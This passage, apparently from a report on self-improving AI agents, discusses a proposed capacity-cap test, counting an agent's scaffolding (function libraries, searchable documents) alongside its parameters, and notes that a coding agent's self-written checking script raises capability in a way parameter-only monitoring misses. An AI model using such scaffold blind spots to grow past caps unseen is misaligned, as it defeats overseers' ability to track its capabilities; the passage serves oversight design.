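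To apply the test, the designers need to know what belongs to the agent. Wang and colleagues suggest counting a coding agent's library of functions, or the documents a search system can consult, as well as a network's parameters. They also want one cap for all the parts together, because small changes to two parts can combine into a large increase in capacity. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) gives an example of a change that someone watching only the model's parameters would miss. A coding agent with a frozen model writes a script that checks its patches more reliably. Every later round can use the script, so the agent can confirm improvements that it couldn't before.

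The test would also have rejected some useful changes. The ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent on SWE-bench include two versions that scored lower than their parents. Two-Gate would have rejected both if it had used those scores. The Darwin Gödel Machine could keep them because it added them to its archive alongside their parents instead of replacing the parents.
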